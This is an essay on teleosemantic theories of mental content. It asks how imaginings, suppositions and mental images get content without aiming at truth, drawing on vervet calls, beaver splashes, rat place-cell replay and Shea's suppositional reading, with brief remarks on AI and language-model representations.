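# AI representations that do not aim at truth, and what proper-function theories say about them

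## Belief, imagination and the theory of proper functions

Representations are states or objects that are about something. A map is about a stretch of country, and the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms. Philosophers call what a representation represents its content, and they call the physical state that carries the content its vehicle. The content of the thought is that blossoms are forming, and its vehicle is presumably a pattern of activity in a brain. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems have representations, the vehicles are patterns of activation in a neural network, meaning patterns in the numbers its units compute from an input.

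Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain how a physical state can have content by appealing to functions of the kind that biologists ascribe to hearts and kidneys. Roughly, on these theories, a state in a monkey's brain represents an eagle because the state is there to help the monkey deal with eagles. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed such theories in the 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) credits them as the first to strongly emphasize how a system uses its representations.

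The standard examples in proper-function theories are states that succeed by matching the world, such as perceptions, beliefs and warning calls. But people also imagine, suppose and pretend, and some AI systems seem to do something comparable. A system can generate a sequence of future states that never come about, and a language model can write a story about people who don't exist. Whether functions can explain the content of such representations depends on how an imagining differs from a belief.

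### Why a false belief is defective and a false imagining is not

Suppose that someone who has never run a kitchen imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. The imagining is false but not defective. If the same person believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it is false, even if it gave them useful confidence in the kitchen. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to ask whether language models have beliefs. The paper distinguishes the two states by their standard of correctness, which is the condition a state must meet to avoid being defective as a state of its kind. Truth is the standard for beliefs but not for imaginings, which is what philosophers mean when they say that belief aims at truth.

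A belief and an imagining can have the same content, such as that this person is the head chef. An imagining can also happen to be true. Amy Kind, in *Imagination and Creative Thinking*, describes looking for lost keys by imagining them under some papers on the desk, where they sometimes turn out to be. So a state counts as an imagining because falsehood alone would not make it defective, not because it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) includes this idea in its definition of imagining as representing something without aiming to capture how things really are, at present and from one's own point of view.

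The same encyclopedia entry also describes an objection from Neil Sinhababu, who argues that the norm of truth is neither sufficient nor necessary for telling imagining from believing. Someone who agrees can distinguish the two by their effects instead. For example, a person will pour water on himself if he believes his pants are on fire, but not if he merely imagines it. Tamar Gendler uses the term "quarantining" for the way imagined events have effects only within the imagined episode, so children who spill pretend tea don't expect a wet table. Quarantining sometimes fails, as when a person who has been imagining a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door.

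The choice between these two ways of distinguishing belief from imagination probably matters less for teleosemantics than it seems to, because teleosemanticists already aim to derive standards of correctness from functions. If truth is the standard for belief, they have to explain what about the function of belief makes it so, and how the function of imagining differs.

### Four states that are easy to confuse

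A state can aim at truth and still be false, as the would-be chef's belief is, and it can even be false nearly every time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the zoology, that the monkeys give this call on the slightest pretext, so that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. This would suit the monkeys well enough, since looking up needlessly does little harm and failing to notice an eagle can be fatal. Nearly all the eagle calls would be false, but each false call would still have gone wrong by the standard for eagle calls, so how often a state is true is little guide to whether truth is its standard.

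Desires and commands can fail to match the world without being false. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates this with a list that a person can use either to decide what goes into a bag or as an inventory of what is already there. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory, but in the bag's contents when the list was meant to determine them. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the other list directive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets out the usual view that descriptive content can be true or false and directive content can be satisfied or unsatisfied.

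Neither a desire nor an imagining is defective just for failing to match how things are, but one of Kind's examples counts against grouping imaginings with the directives. Dave is redecorating his living room. He pictures the walls in a cream paint called natural calico, then in another called almost oyster, and compares the two. He will paint the walls one colour at most, so if each picture were an instruction, at least one would go unfulfilled. Yet Dave still got everything he needed from picturing the rejected colour. Kind notes that an imagining resembles a belief more than a desire in this respect. Borrowing a distinction from Nishi Shah and David Velleman, Kind says that a person who desires something treats it as something to be made true, whereas a person who imagines something treats it as true, at least for the purposes of the exercise. Dave's second picture represents the walls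 as almost oyster, and it isn't defective just because they are a different colour.

### Proper functions

Hearts pump blood, and they also make a thumping noise. Pumping is what they are for. Millikan's term for what a thing is for is its proper function, and the definition looks to history. In the rough version that Millikan (1989) gives, an item can come to have a proper function F in either of two ways:

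- The item is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
- The item is the product of some earlier device that has F as its own proper function, and that normally gets F done by producing items like this one.

A heart meets the condition about copying. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and that is why hearts exist today.

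Because the function comes from history, an item can have a function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so we can say it is malfunctioning. Robert Cummins defended a rival account on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacities of a larger system. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) point out in *Millikan and Her Critics* that a thing with a function in Cummins's sense always performs it. That leaves no room for malfunction, which teleosemanticists need because they aim to explain how a state can misrepresent by explaining how something can fail to do its job.

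Under the condition about products of earlier devices, a new item can have what Millikan calls a derived proper function. For example, a chameleon has a mechanism that adjusts its skin to the surface it is sitting on. On an unusual surface, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. The pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which it derives from the mechanism. The same reasoning covers a thought that nobody has had before, so the novelty of imaginings is not a problem for the theory, and neither is the fact that evolution never had a chance to favour thoughts about French restaurants.

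Processes other than natural selection can also supply the history that proper functions depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists learning, conditioning and the selection of neural connections among the processes to which various teleosemanticists have appealed. Whether training an artificial network also counts is a further question, although *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that the functions relevant to representation need not depend solely on biological evolution.

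### Normal conditions and the beaver's splash

Millikan's favourite example of how function determines content is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when danger is near. Other beavers hear the splash and dive for cover. The mechanism in the first beaver that makes the splash is the producer, and the mechanism in each of the others that responds to it is a consumer. Producer and consumer can also be parts of the same animal. In a frog, for example, the visual system is the producer and the motor system that shoots out the tongue is the consumer.

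In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga reasons from function to content. The consumer's function is to get its owner away from danger, because selection favoured it for that effect. Any explanation of how ancestral consumers succeeded in doing this has to mention that danger was approaching when the splash sounded. Diving when there was no danger wasted time and energy and did nothing to spread the habit. The splash therefore represents danger, the condition that made diving useful.

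Millikan calls an explanation of this sort a Normal explanation, with a capital N to mark the technical sense, and calls the circumstances it has to mention Normal conditions. These conditions can be rare. Nearly all sperm die without meeting an ovum, but the presence of an ovum is still a Normal condition because sperm can't perform their function without one. Papineau treats the jumpy monkeys' eagle call as a call about eagles for the same reason. Monkeys gain nothing by looking up at a cloud, so only the few calls that coincided with an eagle explain why monkeys still respond to the signal.

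A beaver needs oxygen to dive for cover, and a full explanation of its ancestors' escapes would mention oxygen and even gravity, so the theory has to explain why a splash represents danger and not these other conditions. Part of the answer is to use the least detailed explanation that still accounts for the success. The more important part, as Ryder and colleagues explain Millikan's view, is that the range of possible splashes corresponds to a range of possible dangers. A splash at one place and time corresponds to danger at that place and time, and a splash at a different time corresponds to danger at that different time. Oxygen doesn't vary with the splashes in this way. Millikan calls this systematic correspondence a mapping rule, and a condition must be part of the rule to count as content.

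Honeybees use a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction and length of one part of the dance, the waggle run, vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The consumers are mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the dance into a direction of flight. The bees' ancestors reached nectar because dances corresponded to locations by this rule, which assigns a location even to a dance no bee has performed before.

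Directive content depends on the effect that a representation has the function of producing through its consumer, whereas descriptive content depends on the condition that must already hold. Many simple signals have both kinds of content. On Millikan's account, when a hen finds food and calls, the call means that there is food at that spot and also directs the chicks to go there and eat. Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Beaver splashes and bee dances are other examples.

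### Papineau's scheme

In Papineau's summary of the theory of descriptive content, a consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Some condition C ensures that B brings about E. The producer then has the function of producing R when C obtains, and R represents C. For the vervets, R is the eagle call, B is looking up and taking evasive action, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. Papineau stresses that this content doesn't depend on what causes the monkeys to call, because theories that define content by causes have trouble explaining why the call doesn't mean "eagle or cloud or aeroplane".

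The end E can be much more specific than survival. Papineau treats a desire for water as a mechanism whose particular job is to get water into the body. A belief that guides a thirsty animal therefore represents whatever will get it water, even if its stomach is too damaged for the water to do any good. What a representation means depends on how one describes E, as with the signal in a frog's brain that sets off the tongue. Millikan describes the function of the prey-catching system as providing food, so on her account the signal means that there is frog food at a certain place. Papineau argues that the job peculiar to that system is to catch flying insects, since other parts do the swallowing and digesting, so on his account the signal means a flying insect.

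B can also be an internal response, such as forming another representation, rather than a bodily movement. In the visual system, some mechanisms detect edges, and others use the results to construct representations of whole objects. An edge signal represents an edge because the object-building mechanism treats it in a way that is appropriate to edges. This matters for imaginings because much of what people do with them is also internal.

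### Why imagining does not fit

Dave's choice of paint looks like a good candidate for the scheme, because his imagining has a practical use. R is his picture of the living room with almost-oyster walls. The consumer is whatever in Dave compares the options. Its response B might be to rank the colour below natural calico, and its end E is a choice that Dave will be happy with. The trouble arises in four steps:

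1. On the scheme, R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E.
2. If the use of R regularly brings about E while some condition does not hold, and does so with everything working as it should, then that condition is not C.
3. Dave's picture helps him to choose while his walls are still another colour, and that is the ordinary way for such a picture to help.
4. So C is not the walls' being almost oyster, and on the scheme the picture does not represent the walls as almost oyster.

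But the picture does represent the walls that way. If they really were almost oyster, Dave could look at them and wouldn't need the picture.

Papineau has replies to several cases in which truth and success seem to diverge. His reply about the monkeys was that the rare true calls account for all the benefit. That reply doesn't apply to imaginings, because the benefits of picturing a wall in some colour don't depend on a few occasions when the wall already had that colour.

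Papineau also discusses a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing that there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Papineau says the false belief led to a drink by luck, because its specific function was to coordinate the monkey's behaviour with water in the stream, and it failed to do that. Dave's success wasn't luck, because his picture helped him in the same way that such pictures usually help people.

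Papineau's hardest case is a belief that is useful because it is false. He supposes, again without vouching for the facts, that most people overrate their own social standing and that this keeps them enterprising. He answers that such a belief has two functions: it boosts self-esteem, which it can do when false, and like any belief it guides action towards whatever its owner wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, wrongly believing they have high standing, won't get the money, so only a true belief can fulfil the second function. Dave's picture has no such second function, because he doesn't act on the assumption that his walls are almost oyster. If he did, he would be believing this rather than imagining it.

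One could instead use a different condition as C, and for Dave there is an obvious one. His choice will go well only if the picture resembles how the room would look in almost oyster. If he pictures the paint as yellower than it is, he may reject a colour he would have liked. The scheme then gives the picture a content, roughly that the room would look like this in almost oyster. But this is a claim about what would happen if he painted, and the picture would be defective if the claim were false, so we would have replaced a state that doesn't aim at truth with one that does.

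Some philosophers would accept the swap. Langland-Hassan, in *Imaginative Attitudes*, objects that the ordinary conception of sensory imagination leaves no link between when an imagining helps with action and inference and when it is accurate. In other work, Langland-Hassan argues that imagining something often just is having an ordinary belief about what is possible or what happens in a fiction. This is quite plausible for Dave's case. But it is still a revision, because it puts a state that aims at truth where there seemed to be another kind of state, and it works best when an imagining's practical benefit depends on getting something right.

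In Kind's other example, Penny and Priya are playing pirates in a park, where the grass is the ocean and the climbing frames are enemy ships. Kind describes the game as having no real practical purpose, so there is nothing to put in the place of E. Even if play is good for something, perhaps as practice, it is hard to see what C could be. Whatever the girls gain from the game, they gain it with no pirates present, and they would presumably gain much the same from playing astronauts. A mapping rule needs a state of affairs that varies with the imaginings and on which success depends. If there isn't one, the scheme gives the girls' imagining no content, although anyone who overheard them could say what they were imagining.

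Papineau applies the scheme only to what he calls categorical representations, those that convey how things are, such as assertions, beliefs and perceptions. Conjectures, imaginings, hopes and fears are noncategorical: "merely possibilities to be considered". He grants that they are representations with truth conditions, and suggests that once we have explained the categorical kind, "perhaps an account of noncategorical representation can be built on that basis". The scheme as it stands therefore doesn't supply the truth conditions he grants to imaginings. The noncategorical group is also mixed. Kind classes hopes with desires, as attitudes that are satisfied or unsatisfied, so an account that worked for hopes might tell us little about Dave's picture.

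The most natural way to build on the categorical kind is to let imaginings get their content from beliefs. The single code hypothesis of Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, on which beliefs and imaginings share one representational format, gives this some psychological support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Alan Leslie in which children hold a tea party with empty cups. When one cup tips over, the children imagine that it is empty and the others are full, much as they would reason about real tea.

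The experiment makes it likely that the two kinds of state interact in similar ways, but it doesn't explain why content should carry over from one to the other. In teleosemantics, a mapping rule holds for a particular producer and consumer because of how they succeeded in the past, and a consumer that succeeds without the representation matching the world has a different past. Borrowing content also requires truth-aimed states to borrow it from. It is easy to grant that children have such states, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only on text may have none. An alternative is to recognise suppositional content, which a system entertains as a hypothesis, alongside the descriptive and directive kinds. The natural test case for that idea is an animal that works out a route before it moves.

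### Whether a state represents, and what

Imaginings raise two questions that Ward takes from William Ramsey and that any theory of representation has to answer. The first is what makes a physical state function as a representation, and the second is what gives it its content, assuming that it is one. Ramsey thinks that philosophers have neglected the first question in favour of the second, and the encyclopedia entry on teleological theories notes the same tendency among teleosemanticists. He worries that people count too many things as representations. Our immune systems respond reliably to infections, but nobody concludes that they represent infections. Critics reply that Ramsey is too quick to dismiss simple detectors, some of which may well represent when they form part of a larger cognitive system. On either view, a pattern of activations is not a representation merely because it reliably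 correlates with some feature of the input.

Teleosemantics is better suited to the question about content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains why an existing representational state has the content it has, but presupposes the organised downstream use that makes such an explanation possible. Anyone applying the theory to an unfamiliar system therefore first needs independent grounds for thinking that one part of the system produces states for another part to use. This is not an objection to the theory in its own domain.

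With imaginings, the two questions are harder to keep apart than they look. In Artiga's exact formulation, a state R is a representation if and only if its producer has the function of helping a consumer by producing R when some other state of affairs S obtains, and the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success must involve S. S is then the content of R, so the definition of a representation already contains a condition for R to match. In Dave's case we could at least propose a substitute for S, namely how the room would look. For Penny and Priya there seems to be no S, and if so, their imagining is not a representation at all. A teleosemanticist who finds that absurd has to loosen the definition, so that a state can qualify by having a producer and a consumer with suitable functions, regardless of which condition, if any, it has to match.

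## A rat working out a route before it moves

When a rat pauses in an open space, cells in its brain sometimes become active in an order that corresponds to a path across that space. If the rat uses this activity to decide where to go, it is doing something like supposing. This case is useful because neuroscientists can record many of the cells at once and don't have to rely on self-reports of what is imagined.

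### Place cells, online and offline

The hippocampus is a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In rats it contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes recordings from a square arena in which one cell fired when the rat was in the top-right corner and another when it was halfway down the left-hand side. With recordings from enough cells, a researcher can tell from the firing alone where the rat is.

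Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, even though the cells aren't arranged in the hippocampus the way the places are arranged in space. The links between these cells could build up by association as the rat explores, since it passes through nearby places in quick succession.

When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells are offline, meaning that its location no longer drives their firing. They fire instead in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea calls a sequence replay when the rat has taken the route before and preplay when it is about to take it, though many neuroscientists use "replay" for both. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) reports that a sequence lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas walking the same route takes seconds. The review also argues that the rat hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to what the animal experiences.

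### Do rats plan with these sequences?

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. In each trial, the rat first had to find liquid chocolate in a well it couldn't predict. It could then get more from a Home well, whose location changed only between days. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well never repeated, so every journey to Home was a new combination of start and finish. The rats reached Home faster and by shorter paths than they reached the other wells, so they evidently remembered where Home was.

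The electrodes picked up between 103 and 250 active cells per session. Pfeiffer and Foster wrote a program to estimate the rat's position from the firing, and applied it to brief bursts of activity while the rat was still. In 2,028 of these bursts, the estimated position swept smoothly across the arena. The sweeps lasted about 104 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When the rat was away from Home, the sweeps ended at Home more often than anywhere else, and they matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken. Both results held for the first 19 trials, so the sweeps weren't simply copies of earlier journeys. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than Home, the sweeps still matched its next path, and Home featured less in them.

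This is good evidence that the sequences predict what the rat will do, but it doesn't show that the rat uses them to decide. Pfeiffer and Foster could only speculate about how a sequence might guide the later journey. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus isn't working. In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, Home moved each day, so the result may not apply to their rats. If it does, the sequences might accompany the choice without contributing to it.

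Other experiments are more direct evidence against the idea that replay is planning. Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) reports that Anna Gillespie designed a maze to tell whether a replayed sequence matched where the rat had been or where it was about to go. She found little evidence that sequences reliably matched the next move. More often they matched places where the rat had recently found a reward. Her colleague Loren Frank doesn't rule out a role for replay in planning, because it may help update a map that the rat uses later.

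The disagreement continues. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026) supports Frank's view, suggesting that replay may train the brain's model of the world for future use rather than dictate the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a computer model that reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour, although the paper allows that other brain systems might sometimes use a replay to make a decision. By contrast, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reports evidence consistent with planning: sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ according to its destination. The planning hypothesis is still open, but it is far from established that rats routinely choose routes by comparing sequences. Shea's argument about content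 depends on the assumption that they do.

### Shea's theory of content

The teleosemantic theories of Millikan and Papineau appeal to what a consumer does with a representation. Shea's theory is also teleosemantic but does not appeal to consumers. A single place cell firing offline has no obvious consumer, since its activity affects behaviour only by interacting with the activity of many other cells.

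Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, and if a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised it. For example, if a rat once found food at a certain spot, the reward reinforced its habit of going there, and it can now get there from many places by many routes, then getting to that spot is a task function of the rat.

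Content arises when the processing inside a system exploits relations between its internal states and the world in order to perform a task function. One such relation is correlation. A place cell's firing correlates with the rat's being in a particular spot, and the rat can exploit this to learn that pressing a lever there produces food. The other is structural correspondence, in which a relation between vehicles mirrors a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on things if some mapping f assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for any vehicles a and b:

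V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b))

For place cells, V is the relation of activating one another, H is the relation of being close together, and f assigns each cell its place.

Structural correspondences are easy to find. If any mapping is allowed, the pebbles on a parade ground correspond to the towns and rivers of India. Shea therefore requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to V, the relation among the representations, and that H, the relation among the things represented, matter to the system's task functions. The correspondence must also directly help explain how the system performs those functions. Vervet alarm calls don't meet the first requirement. The calls can be ranked to correspond to how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys never compare one call with another, so the ranking doesn't affect what they do.

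The rat's place cells pass, if Shea is right about planning. In his simplified version, the rat goes through several sequences of cell activity that lead to the food, then follows the shortest. Short sequences correspond to short routes only because cells that activate one another stand for nearby places. So one cell's activation of another represents that the two places are close together.

### Two readings of a single cell

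Suppose a rat is at the edge of the arena and has a place cell for a spot x in the middle. When the rat is at x, the cell's firing represents that the rat is there. When the cell fires offline, during planning, it can't represent this, because the planning works well while the rat is somewhere else. The firing doesn't seem to direct the rat to x either, since x may lie on a route that the rat considers and then rejects. Shea concludes that the cell's offline activity has neither descriptive nor directive content, and offers two explanations.

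One possibility is that the content is suppositional, roughly "suppose you were at x". The cell for x then activates the cell for a neighbouring place, y. The link between the cells represents that y is near x, and the firing of the cell for y amounts to the conclusion that y would be nearby. Shea describes this as a kind of conditional reasoning. This reading is attractive because the cell keeps the same complete condition, that the rat is at x, whether it is online or offline. Only the mode changes, from representing the condition as holding to representing it as a supposition. The same cell might also have directive content at another moment. Shea imagines that once the rat has set off, the cell for the next place on the route serves as a target, and the rat moves to reduce the difference between the target and its current position.

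The alternative is that the content is unsaturated, meaning it has no condition for being correct. A dot that stands for Cardiff on a map isn't true or false by itself, but two dots a certain distance apart can represent, rightly or wrongly, how far Cardiff is from Swansea. Similarly, a cell firing offline might stand for a place without representing anything about it. Shea considers this because one cell firing alone offline has no useful effect, whereas two linked cells can help find a route. He contrasts the cells with the bee dance, in which each part has its own condition for being correct. If the part that indicates distance were too indistinct to read, the dance would still convey the direction of the nectar.

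On the unsaturated reading, a cell would have to switch from a complete content online to an incomplete one offline, which Shea thinks counts slightly against that reading. But it makes the reasoning simpler to explain, because the reasoning then needs only ordinary claims such as that x is near y. Shea doesn't choose between the two readings, and notes that one could combine them, as we might when asking someone to "consider Nisha for a moment". He also leaves open whether the suppositional content he describes matches anything people do when they suppose.

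Whether the rat has content that doesn't aim at truth depends largely on which reading is right. If the cell's content is unsaturated, it isn't false, but only because, like a name, it makes no claim. Every complete content in the process would then be a claim about distances, and those claims aim at truth. Only the suppositional reading gives the rat a state that represents something as being so and isn't defective when it is not so.

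On both readings, the links between the cells do aim at truth. Shea classes their content as descriptive because planning relies on the places already being close together and doesn't bring them together. If the cells for two distant places came to activate each other, the rat would underestimate the distance between them and might take a longer route, and the false link would explain the mistake. The fact that the rat isn't at x doesn't explain any mistake. So if the suppositional reading is correct, a single process combines suppositions, which can be false without being defective, with links that are defective if they are false. People reason this way too, as when someone who supposes that they have missed the last train home still needs true beliefs about the taxis.

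The rat example also helps answer a difficulty for the proposal that imaginings borrow their content from beliefs, which is to explain why a state should keep its content when it has a different use. A plausible answer for place cells is that a route found offline is useful only if the cells stand for the same places during planning as when the rat walks the route. If the cell for x stood for somewhere else during planning, the rat would go the wrong way. Papineau's scheme can't accommodate this explanation as it stands, because it requires a condition that makes the use of each state succeed, and the rat's being at x doesn't make planning succeed.

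Borrowing may not require every cell to have an online use. Shea imagines a new place cell that never responds to the rat's actual location but is linked to the cells around it. He argues that these links would be enough for it to represent a place.

### Millikan on thought that waits for action

Millikan's account leads to a similar choice for a different reason. She holds that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude", so any state with a complete content must be descriptive, directive or something else. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, she allows that parts of a representation have content derivatively, by contributing to the truth condition of the whole, which is close to the unsaturated reading. But if an offline cell has a complete content of its own, it needs an attitude, and neither the descriptive nor the directive kind seems to fit.

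Pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the hen's food call, connect directly with action. Millikan argues that they are more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive representations. To use either of the pure kinds, an animal must be able to make inferences, since it has to combine descriptions with goals and directives with facts.

In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan (2008) describes how representations might have become independent of immediate action. A newborn rat pup turns and sucks whenever a nipple touches its face. A few days later it does this only when hungry, so it can now detect the nipple without responding. In more sophisticated animals, the same perceptual state serves many purposes and no longer carries one particular instruction. An animal with a map of its surroundings can also search for a path in its head, which Millikan says is quicker and safer than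 searching outdoors. To use the map, the animal has to match a place on it with a place it perceives, and Millikan counts this as an inference even when a bee does it. She attributes imagining one chain of events after another only to what Daniel Dennett calls Popperian creatures, which try things out in their heads.

The rat's sequences may be only directive or pushmi-pullyu representations. A sequence that corresponds to the path the rat then takes could be an instruction to take that path, and Pfeiffer and Foster's main result fits this at least as well as it fits supposing. Millikan also treats the representation of something an animal could do as directive, arguing that there would be no reason to represent such possibilities if the animal never acted on any of them. She cites evidence that people imagine a movement partly with the brain area that produces it, perhaps by inhibiting its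 normal connections to the motor pathways. On this view, an offline route that the rat doesn't follow could be an instruction that it held back.

Only sequences that the rat doesn't follow could therefore settle this. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) reports a few from a maze in which some arms delivered shocks. In one rat, two sequences just before the choice ran up a shock arm, and the rat then took the safe arm. If those sequences helped, they presumably did so by steering the rat away from the arm they ran up, which would be an odd way for an instruction to work. In another rat, two pairs of sequences ran up a shock arm and then up the safe one, as if the rat were deliberating, but it had no free choice on those trials. This is very little evidence. The vast majority of sequences occurred at the main reward site between trials, and the study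 concludes that they are unlikely to underlie route planning.

### What would make a state suppositional?

The shock arm example suggests that suppositional states function differently from descriptive and directive ones. A descriptive state does its job Normally only when its condition holds, and a directive state does its job by bringing its condition about. A suppositional state would help by taking the system through the consequences of a condition, whether or not the condition holds or ever will. For this to work, the system must draw roughly the consequences it would draw if the condition held, without acting as though it does.

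The rat meets the last two requirements reasonably well. Offline activity spreads from the cell for x to the cells for x's neighbours, the places the rat could reach directly from x. The rat also doesn't seem to mistake the sequence for its real position. After a sequence that ended at Home, it still typically had to walk there to get its chocolate, and often did. It would have had no reason to set off if it had taken itself to be there already. The rat's stillness during the sequence isn't evidence of this, because Pfeiffer and Foster only looked for sequences while the rat was still.

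It is much less clear whether the sequences help in the right way, because that depends on the dispute about planning. If replay serves to keep a map up to date, a cell firing offline might represent that the rat was at x, which would be a defective memory if the rat wasn't there. Even that may be too simple, because a moving rat's place cells also fire in rapid sweeps towards places ahead, and *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) suggests that these sweeps, rather than the paths the rat has walked, may shape later replay. A theory based on functions should accept that the same firing could be a memory in one use and a supposition in another, so nobody can tell what a sequence represents from the sequence alone.

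The unsaturated reading is also hard to rule out. If the offline process only compares the lengths of routes, it uses distances between places and does not seem to draw any consequence of *being at* x. The suppositional reading would be stronger if a single offline cell had some of the effects that arriving at the place would have. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (2015) discusses one way this might happen, in which the rat first predicts an outcome and then evaluates it in light of what it currently wants. Neurons in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, respond to actual rewards and also to cues that predict them. If an offline place cell could set off such a response, its firing would have one of the effects of arriving. But according to the paper, parts of this account lack direct evidence, and a defender of the unsaturated reading could reply that the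 rat is just using the descriptive claim that there is food at x.

A model in *Exploring replay* (2025) would be harder to accommodate in that way. A simulated animal is unsure whether barriers block the two ends of a corridor. It replays moves inside the corridor as if it had already learned something about the first barrier. To do this it has to represent a way through as open, which is a complete condition that can hold or fail to hold, not merely a place. Real rats might do something similar, since there is evidence that the hippocampus constructs sequences through spaces the animal hasn't explored. But researchers who decoded the activity based on the rat's current beliefs would probably miss this kind of replay, even if it were helping the rat find a way through.

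## A person picturing a unicorn

A rat plans routes with the same place cells that track its position when it walks, so their activity during planning plausibly gets its content from that tracking. A person's mental picture of a unicorn can't get its content from a similar earlier use, because nobody has ever seen or dealt with a unicorn.

### What mental imagery is

Visualising an apple with your eyes closed is an example of what psychologists call mental imagery. Following scientific usage, Nanay's *Mental Imagery* (2023) defines it as "perceptual representation that is not directly triggered by sensory input". Sensory input is the stimulation of a sense organ from outside, as when light hits the retina. If you hear a friend's voice on the phone with your eyes closed and their face comes to mind, your visual representation of the face counts as imagery because the sound triggered it indirectly,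 through hearing.

The definition depends on how a state comes about, not on how it feels, which seems sensible because people can be wrong about whether they are perceiving or imagining. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1910 experiment in which people tried to imagine things such as a banana and failed to notice that faint pictures of the same things were appearing on a screen. It also describes people with aphantasia, who have little or no imagery but behave quite typically in several tasks that seem to require it. Presumably they can think about unicorns too, in which case an image is only one of the possible vehicles for this content.

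Imagery can also occur without imagining. When you look at an apple, your visual system represents the side that faces away from you, and Nanay counts this as imagery because no light from that side reaches your eyes. If someone has taken a bite out of the back, that representation is wrong. Beliefs, desires and memories can use images as well. So the definition doesn't explain why the image of a unicorn represents a unicorn, or why it isn't defective when there is no unicorn there.

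On one account Nanay uses, early visual states are representations because they have the function of carrying information about something external. The primary visual cortex sometimes represents an edge where there is only an illusory one, and on this account it misrepresents because it has failed to perform that function. This works well for perception, but if we judged the pictured unicorn by the same function, it would be the same kind of mistake.

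### No unicorn to cause the picture or make it useful

On a causal theory, a perception represents an apple partly because light bouncing off an apple led to the perception. Müller points out in *How to Visualize the Non-Existent* that no light from a unicorn has ever reached anyone's eyes.

Theories based on selection have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that they may work for contents about food, shelter and mates, but not for contents about the future or things that don't exist, because those contents can't have affected anyone's fitness. Papineau could rely on the few vervet calls that coincided with an eagle, but no unicorn has ever been present when someone pictured one.

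### Can an image inherit its object from a perception?

Müller suggests that images get their objects from perceptions that they resemble in the brain. He calls this the Principle of Object Inheritance:

A mental image represents an object if and only if the image corresponds neurobiologically to some perception that represents that object.

The correspondence has to be a likeness in brain activity, because if it meant having the same object, the principle would presuppose what it is supposed to explain. As evidence for the likeness, Müller cites VanRullen and Reddy, who trained neural networks on brain scans of people looking at celebrities' faces and could then use the networks to identify faces that people were only visualising. The principle leaves open how perceptions come to represent things, so a teleosemanticist could add a functional account of that.

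Müller raises three problems for his own principle. The first concerns picturing a unicorn. An image can inherit only what some perception represents, and Müller argues that we never perceive things that don't exist. A functional theorist might dispute this because perceptions can misrepresent. Someone who sees a horse with a false horn at dusk, for example, may see it as a unicorn. But then we would have to explain how that perception represents a unicorn, which is no easier than explaining how the image does.

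People can also imagine things that exist but that nobody has perceived. After looking at photographs from the Curiosity rover on Mars, you might imagine a rock formation from an angle nobody has observed it from. We could say your image corresponds to a perception someone would have had from there, but it is unclear how an image can inherit anything from a perception that never took place.

The last problem is that seeing a wax apple and seeing a real one produce similar brain activity. An image that corresponds to one perception therefore also corresponds to the other, and the principle doesn't determine which apple the image is of. Müller, who finds this problem the most instructive, concludes that an image inherits a look, which the two apples share, and not a particular object. On this view, we visualise how unicorns look rather than unicorns themselves.

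This removes the need to choose between the apples, but I don't think it solves the problem of the unicorn. If nobody has perceived a unicorn, I doubt that an image could inherit a unicorn's look from a perception either. Most people have seen drawings of unicorns, but a child who has only heard one described can picture it too, so we still need to know how people get new looks from old ones. Also, a look by itself, like a name, is neither true nor false. That would explain why the picture isn't false, but someone who pictures a unicorn in the garden seems to represent more than a look, namely that there is a unicorn in the garden.

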